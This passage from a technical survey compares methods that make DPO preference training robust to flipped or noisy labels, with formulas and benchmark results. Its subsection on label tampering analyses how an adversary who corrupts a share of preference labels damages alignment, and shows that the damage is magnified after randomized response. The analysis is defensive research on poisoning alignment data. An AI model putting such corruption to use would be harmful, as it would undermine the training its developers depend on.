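Weng and colleagues show that the logistic loss, when it uses the likelihood of the flipped label, is near-optimal in how its error depends on n and ε. An earlier analysis of this exact likelihood had produced a worse rate, so researchers had thought that the setting required a specially corrected loss like the robust one. The new result shows that the fault lay in the earlier analysis. Maximum likelihood estimates the probabilities of the recorded labels as accurately as it would for any other data. Each of these probabilities equals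 ε + (1 − 2ε) times the clean probability, so an error in it corresponds to an error 1/(1 − 2ε) times as large in the clean probability. No method can avoid that factor, which is why the loss is near-optimal. The result doesn't extend to plain DPO, which at b = 0.5 would learn a gap of 0.23 where the true gap is 1.

The choice of corrected loss made no visible difference in an experiment by Weng and colleagues. They trained GPT2-large on 1,442 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, with b = 0.5 and the χPO margin in all runs. The trained policies beat the starting model in 61.5% of comparisons with the exact likelihood, 62.0% with the robust loss and 61.6% with a squared loss. Results varied more between random seeds, by two to three percentage points, than between losses.

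The exact likelihood has the same guarantee and similar results, and it looks like the safer default. At ε = 0.2 its loss never exceeds 1.61. On a pair that the model contradicts by a margin of 3, it exerts a force of 0.12, compared with 0.95 for DPO and 1.29 for the robust loss. It can still drive a singly labelled pair towards an infinite margin, but only slowly, as DPO does. The drawback of the weak force is that a model that is confidently wrong about a correctly labelled pair will learn slowly from it.

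### When someone also tampers with the labels

Zhou and colleagues consider an adversary who can inspect the dataset and set a share α of the labels at will. Some of robust DPO's error then remains however much data there is. This remaining error is proportional to √α in general, and the error in the estimated weights is proportional to α if the comparisons vary enough in every feature direction. Knowing the flip rate doesn't help, because the adversary's changes don't average out.

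Tampering with labels can also do more damage after randomized response than before it. If the tampering comes first, the random flips dilute the false labels along with the true ones, and the correction restores both to their original weight. If it comes afterwards, the false labels are not diluted, but the correction still magnifies them by 1/(1 − 2ε). At b = 0.5 that factor is 4.1, so corrupting 1% of the labels after randomization can do as much damage as corrupting 4% before it. Zhou and colleagues also found that later corruption did more harm in experiments with GPT2-large, which is outside the linear setting of their proof.

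Weng and colleagues find the same factor for χPO with a squared loss and show that it is unavoidable. Their adversary is weaker, though, because it replaces labels at random without looking at the data. They use the squared loss because it is bounded, which limits the effect of any one false label. Whether the logistic loss has a comparable guarantee under tampering is an open question. For now, stronger privacy makes a dataset more vulnerable to anyone who can alter the labels after collection.

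## Methods that reweight, relabel or discard suspect pairs

A single flip rate overcorrects some pairs and undercorrects others, so many newer methods estimate the reliability of each pair separately. Most use the model being trained to do this. If its margin m in favour of the recorded winner is very negative, the label is unlikely under the model, and the method gives the pair less weight, reverses its label or drops it.

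### Discounting surprising pairs

DPO pushes a pair's margin up with a force of σ(−m), which is largest when the model contradicts the label. ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, multiplies this by a factor that shrinks as the contradiction grows:

force = c · σ(−m) · (1 + a · σ(m))

Here a sets how cautious the method is, and c = 4a/(1 + a)² keeps the largest force at 1. For a given a, the force depends only on the margin. At the paper's recommended value of a = 14, the force is about 1 at a margin of 0 and 0.39 at −3, and it never drops below 0.25, however surprising the label is.

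The corresponding loss is c · [L(m) + a · σ(−m)], where L is the DPO loss. Because σ(−m) lies between 0 and 1, no single pair can dominate the second term. Random flips also leave that term's optimum unchanged as long as the better response wins more than half of its recorded comparisons, since the term is then smallest when the model is certain of that response. But minimizing this term alone makes the model just as certain when raters really are divided. With a at 14 and unlimited labels, the full loss turns a 60–40 split into a fitted preference of 88%. Liang and colleagues keep the DPO term partly to protect minority views, but it protects them only a little at this setting.

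Dr. DPO reaches a similar rule from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model against the least favourable data distribution within some distance of the observed one. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) adds this to DPO with one line of code. The set it considers contains every reweighting of the training pairs within a certain KL divergence of the original data. A literal worst case would put more weight on pairs with large losses, which would give flipped pairs even more influence. Dr. DPO in effect reverses the sign, and weights each pair by

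exp(−L(m)/λ) = σ(m)^(1/λ)

divided by the batch average of the same quantity. With λ at 1, this is equivalent to maximizing the average of σ(m) over the batch, so the optimum is the same as for ROPO's second term. With λ at 2 and many votes per pair, the fitted reward gaps are twice as large as the votes imply.

### Dropping pairs and replacing them

ROPO also filters the data, alternating between training with the loss above and dropping the 20% of pairs with the largest losses. To keep the prompts, it samples several new responses from the policy for each dropped prompt and pairs them with the two original responses, always treating the original as the better one. It then adds the new pair with the smallest loss to the dataset.

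The shape of the loss matters for filtering because clean and flipped pairs have to be distinguishable before training has converged. If 60% of raters prefer a response and 30% of labels are flipped, DPO's optimum gives a correctly recorded winner a 54% chance of being preferred and a wrongly recorded one 46%. A model that is off by more than 4 percentage points can put the two in the wrong order. Under ROPO's second term the optimal values are 100% and 0%, so a model can be much further off and still order them correctly.

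In a test on TL;DR, flipped pairs made up 60% of the fifth with the largest ROPO losses, but only about 34% of the fifth with the largest DPO losses. If a fifth of all labels were flipped, discarding the fifth with the largest ROPO losses would lower the flip rate among the remaining pairs from 20% to 10%, and would remove one in ten of the correctly labelled pairs. Discarding the fifth with the largest DPO losses would lower the flip rate only to 16.5%.

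In Liang and colleagues' results, ROPO's new loss appears to matter more than its filtering, which they call the most effective part of the method. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Mistral-7B's win rate was 82.7% with DPO and 86.3% with the new loss alone. Adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and then adding new pairs lowered it to 87.7%.

ROPO's largest gains were on TL;DR, where Mistral-7B scored 79.0% without added flips and 75.8% with 40% added flips, against DPO's 63.0% and 49.6%. The 16-point lead without added flips suggests that something besides noise resistance contributes. The replacement pairs train the policy to prefer the dataset's summaries to its own, and the test compares the policy's summaries with those in the dataset.

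### Guarding against an uncertain vote

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that protecting against changes in the whole dataset makes training too cautious, since it includes prompts that hardly ever occur. Their method, DPO-PRO, lets only the preference probability vary. It starts from a soft label q, which can be a share of votes or an AI judge's estimate, and considers every probability p for which

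(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ r

where r sets the size of the range. The worst case moves q away from the response the model favours by √(r · q(1 − q)), or to 0 or 1 if that is nearer. Because L(m) − L(−m) = −m, the result is the soft-label loss plus a penalty of

√(r · q(1 − q)) · |m|

When r is 0.05, a 90% vote gives a fitted preference of 83%, and any split closer than about 61–39 gives a margin of 0.

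DPO-PRO handles surprising pairs in the opposite way from ROPO. If the model contradicts a majority vote, the worst case strengthens that vote and pushes the model harder towards it. The method instead discourages confidence about pairs on which the votes are divided. Kim, Verma and colleagues report that DPO-PRO was more robust than DPO and earlier distributionally robust variants in tests with noisy preferences.

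With a hard label, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty vanishes and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. To use the penalty, a developer with one vote per pair has to soften the labels, as conservative DPO does, or get probabilities from a reward model.

### Estimating whether a label is correct

*RE-PO* (2025) treats the correctness of each label as a hidden variable. It assumes that annotator k is right with probability h, and alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that a label is correct, given the current model:

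w = hσ(m) / [hσ(m) + (1 − h)σ(−m)]

For an annotator who is right 80% of the time, w, the probability that a label is correct, is 0.80 at a margin of 0 and 0.17 at a margin of −3. The second step trains the policy with w as a soft label and updates h, the annotator's estimated accuracy, using the average w of their labels.

In RE-PO, the force on a pair is w − σ(m), which is 0.12 at a margin of −3. The exact likelihood loss for a known flip rate of 20% has the same force, so RE-PO is that loss with the flip rate estimated separately for each annotator. Estimating these rates requires records of which annotator labelled each pair. If all labels come from one source, RE-PO has only one rate to estimate.

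Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add a third possibility, that the pair is a tie and should not push the policy either way. Their method standardizes each margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. From the result, z, it computes three scores:

- correct: s₁ · exp(z/τ)
- flipped: s₂ · exp(−z/τ)
- tie: s₃ · exp(−|z|/τ′)

The s values are starting weights, and τ and τ′ control how sharply the scores respond to z. Dividing the scores by their sum gives the weights on three losses: L(m), L(−m), and a tie loss that pulls the margin towards 0. Training begins with plain DPO, and afterwards each pair shifts to the mixed loss only to the extent that one of its three weights dominates.

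With equal starting weights and both temperatures at 1, a z of −2 gives the flipped case a weight of 96%. But z measures a pair's margin relative to those of other pairs. If the average margin has reached 3 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 1 also has a z of −2. PLC-DPO would then mostly reverse a label to which the model assigns a 73% probability of being right.

Cho, Ahn and Yun's diagnostics suggest that this happens. When they corrupted 5% of the labels, the flipped case received 27% of the total weight, and when they corrupted 30%, it received 47%. Natural errors in the data probably explain some of the gap between 5% and 27%. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was only slightly higher for pairs that most raters called ties (0.100) than for unanimous pairs (0.081).

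Even so, reversing labels seems to help. On four benchmarks without added label flips, the full method won an average of 59.0% of comparisons with DPO. Without label reversal, it won 51.6%, and a version that only reduced the weight of uncertain pairs won 53.4%.

### Labels that move during training

Iterative data smoothing moves each label towards the model's prediction after every pass. POWER-DL, the method in *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024), also moves labels this way during training, but is meant to preserve the initial model's preferences on rarely compared pairs, because a few unlucky comparisons may teach a good initial model to avoid a good response.

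One method computes the label that would make the gradient zero, then moves the current label a fraction g of the way towards it at each step. For a pair with a single recorded winner, the zero-gradient label is σ(m), so the update has the same form as in iterative data smoothing.

In their model the margin and the label change in fixed proportion, so the margin can never move further in total than

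(learning rate) · (the pair's share of the data) / g

With a learning rate of 1 and g at 0.01, a pair that makes up a thousandth of the data moves by at most 0.1. A pair that makes up half of the data can move by up to 50, a limit that doesn't restrict it in practice, so it converges to the observed win rate. Iterative data smoothing pulls rare pairs towards 50%, whereas this method leaves them at the initial model's preference.

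The theory treats every response separately. In a real preference dataset, nearly every pair appears only once, so whether a pair counts as well-covered depends on how the network generalizes from similar pairs, which the theorem doesn't address.

POWER-DL combines the moving labels with a new objective, which divides log-probabilities by response length and adds a supervised term on the preferred responses. Rashidinejad and Tian tested it on four combinations of Llama-3-8B models and datasets. The new objective alone raised DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.2 to 11.1 points, and the moving labels added another 2.0 to 3.6. They did not flip any labels in these tests, so the results support the method more as a general improvement than as a remedy for wrong labels.

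### Learned weights

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, let a small network choose the weights. Its inputs are the margin m and the sum of the two responses' implied rewards. From these it computes two numbers, A and B, and gives the pair a weight of

σ(A · m + B)

In principle, suitable weights can fully correct for random flips. With a true reward gap of 1 and 20% of labels flipped, labels favoring the better response need to count 1.54 times as much as labels favoring the worse one. But setting that ratio requires knowing the true preference, so the network needs some other signal to learn from.

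Qu and colleagues train a network to weight preference pairs without needing clean labels. They translate a prompt into Chinese and back into English, and assume that the rewording should not change which response is better. In each step, the algorithm makes a trial update of the policy with the current weights and checks whether the updated policy's confident preferences stay the same after the rewording. It then adjusts the weighting network to improve this consistency and makes the real update.

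They trained Llama-2-7B with the method on randomly flipped labels and had GPT-5.1 compare its answers with those of a DPO model trained on the same labels. On TL;DR, the method won about 61% of comparisons at flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. On HH-RLHF, it won 65%, 74% and 41% at the same rates. The 41% is still a lead, because DPO won only about 17% and many comparisons were ties.

The network's advantage over a simpler rule is less certain. A fixed weight of σ(m), which is almost the same as Dr. DPO with λ at 1, had win rates of 55%, 62% and 49% on TL;DR. The learned weights did better at 20% and 40%, but raising the consistency check's confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 lowered the result at 20% from 62% to 51%, a larger difference than the one between learned and fixed weights.

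### Weights from local geometry

Geometric anchoring, from Cho, Kim and Kim, asks how fragile a pair's margin is. For each batch, it finds the small change in the model's parameters that most reduces the average margin. The anchor gap G is how far an individual pair's margin falls under that change, and the pair's weight is

β · σ(γ − βG)

where γ is a target margin. The method needs no extra labels. A pair can be fragile because it pulls hard on the parameters or because it pulls in the same direction as the rest of the batch.

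The second reason is a little awkward, since correct pairs tend to push the model in the same direction. In practice, flipped pairs had only slightly larger gaps. With 20% of labels flipped, the flipped pairs received 17% less weight on average by the end of one pass through the data.

With 20% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate was 27.8% with geometric anchoring, 27.4% with Dr. DPO and 25.1% with SimPO. Geometric anchoring reached 35.7% with the original labels, so the flips lowered its win rate by 7.9 points, slightly more than the 7 points SimPO lost. It outperformed SimPO in both conditions but was no less sensitive to noise by this measure.

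### Reweighting individual tokens

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, point out that a wrong label doesn't make every word in a response misleading. Someone who mistakenly marks "The capital of Australia is Sydney, as it is the largest city" as the better answer has endorsed one false claim and several harmless words. PORT therefore weights the terms that make up the DPO margin, one for each token position t:

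w_t = 1.5 · exp(−0.3 · (F_l − F_w))

The policy gives a probability to the preferred response's token at that position and another to the rejected response's token. F_w and F_l are the respective percentile ranks of these probabilities within the batch. A position counts for less if the rejected token is much more probable than the preferred one. Computing the ranks requires no extra forward pass.

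PORT compares tokens by position, matching the fiftieth token of one answer with the fiftieth of the other, even though the two may be unrelated. The weights also vary little, from 1.1 to 2.0, and when they average about 1.5 they have much the same effect as raising β by half. Some of PORT's advantage may come from this larger effective β, so a fair test would tune DPO's β as carefully as PORT's two constants.

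### Why the papers' results disagree

The table compares these methods with standard DPO trained on the same randomly flipped labels. Each row gives percentages at flip rates of 20% and 40%.

| Method | Test | DPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROPO | TL;DR, win rate, Mistral-7B | 56.8 / 49.6 | 77.8 / 75.8 |
| PORT | HH-RLHF, win rate | 59.3 / 53.4 | 68.5 / 65.9 |
| Dr. DPO | HH-RLHF, ranking accuracy, Pythia-2.8B | 62.9 / 57.0 | 64.2 / 58.8 |
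| Geometric anchoring | HH-RLHF, ranking accuracy, Pythia-2.8B | 62.9 / 57.0 | 64.9 / 59.8 |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable. Papers that test the same baseline often reach opposite conclusions. Zhu, Wei and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with 30% of labels flipped and found that conservative DPO beat plain DPO on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with a win rate of 60.5% versus 56.8%. Qu and colleagues used the same model and flip rate on TL;DR and found that conservative DPO won only 11% of direct comparisons with plain DPO and lost about 35%. Conservative DPO moves the policy less at a given β, so it may compare well with plain DPO when plain DPO overfits and poorly when a short run underfits.

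ROPO's results are just as mixed. Cho, Ahn and Yun compared six methods with DPO across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, using one fixed recipe for each method. On UltraFeedback, ROPO won 59.6% of comparisons on average, close to PLC-DPO's 60.7%. Across all 57 combinations, ROPO averaged 46.7%, with a low of 12.7%, while PLC-DPO averaged 60.5%. Dr. DPO and RE-PO averaged 50.3% and 49.2%, no better than DPO. The study's main runs made a single pass over the data, which gives ROPO little opportunity to alternate between training and filtering.

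PLC-DPO's own results with flipped labels are harder to interpret. With 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, it won 67%, 66%, 71% and 62% of comparisons, but the opponent was DPO trained on the original labels. The test had only 80 prompts and one training run per setting, so chance could shift each figure by about 10 points. Results also depend on the judge. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained without added flips, PLC-DPO scored 61.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and ROPO 58.9% with a reward model as judge, but 56.8% and 56.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging a sample of 200 prompts.

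### Does a large loss mean that the label is wrong?

At the start of DPO training, every pair has a margin of 0 and therefore the same loss, so loss can't be used to identify suspect labels. Differences appear only as the model generalizes from other pairs. A large loss later in training means that a label conflicts with what the model learned from most labels on similar pairs. The label may be wrong, but the pair may also be an exception or a difficult case, or its rater may have a minority preference.

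Experiments with deliberately flipped labels show how often the first explanation holds. Among the fifth of pairs that geometric anchoring weighted least, 30% of labels were flipped and 70% were original. Overall, 20% were flipped. When Cho, Ahn and Yun flipped 20% of labels, a flipped pair had a higher "flipped" weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Qu and colleagues' network separated flipped from unflipped pairs well on TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, giving average weights of 0.72 and 0.33. On HH-RLHF with 40% flipped, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50.

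A low margin is a more reliable sign of a wrong label when it is extreme. When Wang and colleagues checked HH-RLHF, GPT-4 rejected most of the labels with the lowest margins. A filter that removes a few percent of a dataset can therefore be quite accurate, but one that removes a fifth will probably discard many correct labels.

Whether that matters depends on what the model would have learned from the discarded pairs. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) identified difficult pairs in UltraFeedback by their high validation loss, and found that training on them lowered the win rate by 9.4% across four starting models. Cho, Kim and Kim ranked pairs by anchor gap before training, then trained with SimPO on 30% of the data. The least fragile pairs led to an AlpacaEval 2 score of 13.8, a random sample to 12.8, and the most fragile to 9.8. The model trained on the most fragile pairs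 still ranked held-out pairs about as well as the one trained on the random sample (61.8% against 61.0%), but it moved further from its starting point.

Dropping hard pairs can thus improve chat scores even if their labels are correct. Neither result shows that the pairs were mislabelled, and a larger model might learn something useful from pairs that only destabilize a smaller one.

Discarding high-loss pairs is worse for minority preferences. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer brief answers to a type of question and 20% prefer detailed ones. A model that has learned this split has a loss of 0.22 on each majority label and 1.61 on each minority label. Dropping the 20% of labels with the highest loss therefore removes every minority label and nothing else. The remaining data are unanimous, so the best-fitting margin is infinite. Chat benchmarks with a single judge would not show that the minority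 preference had been removed.

The same weakness appears when label errors share a bias, because the correct labels then become the surprising ones. When Cho, Kim and Kim flipped labels to favour short responses, Dr. DPO's accuracy fell from 66.2% with no flips to 44.9%, below chance, at a flip rate of 40%. DPO's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 52.0%. Geometric anchoring beat both at flip rates of 10% to 30%, but at 40% it also scored 52.0%.

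### The cost in speed

Methods that give less weight to surprising pairs are slow to learn from a correct label when the model strongly favors the other response. The table gives the force on a single pair relative to the force at a margin of 0. The last column shows how long gradient descent takes to raise the margin from −3 to 0, as a multiple of DPO's time, assuming all the methods have the same force at a margin of 0.

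| Method | Force at m = −3 | Force at m = 3 | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.9 | 0.09 | 1 |
| RE-PO, 80% reliability | 0.40 | 0.12 | 1.9 |
| ROPO, a = 14 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 2.3 |
| Dr. DPO, λ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 3.3 |

Dr. DPO takes 13 times as long as DPO to correct a margin of −5. ROPO takes less than 4 times as long as DPO, because its force never falls below a quarter of its maximum. PLC-DPO may never correct the margin, since reversing the label pushes it further in the wrong direction.

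In return, flipped labels lose much of their influence. In the earlier example with 10% of labels flipped, the flipped pairs' share of the total force late in training is 69% under DPO, 21% under ROPO and 10% under Dr. DPO. Other pairs that contain the same lesson can also correct a mistake, so the delay matters most for lessons that only a few pairs contain.

Reducing a pair's weight works worst at the beginning of training. Zhu, Wei and colleagues show that, under uniform random flips, it removes more correct signal than noise at that stage. It helps only when the flip rate exceeds the average probability the model gives to the wrong response, which starts at 50%. With 20% of labels flipped, that probability must fall below 20%, which corresponds to a typical margin of about 1.4.

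PLC-DPO starts with a period of plain DPO, which fits this analysis. Removing both that period and the rule that ignores uncertain cases lowered the method's average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 48.9%, so premature correction was slightly worse than no correction.

Some methods also need more computation. PORT and PLC-DPO reuse quantities that DPO already computes, whereas Qu and colleagues' method makes a trial update and extra loss evaluations at every step. Geometric anchoring takes roughly twice as long per step as SimPO. When both were used to train Mistral-7B on the original labels for the same total time, SimPO completed two passes and reached a length-corrected win rate of 33.0%, while geometric anchoring completed one and reached 35.7%.
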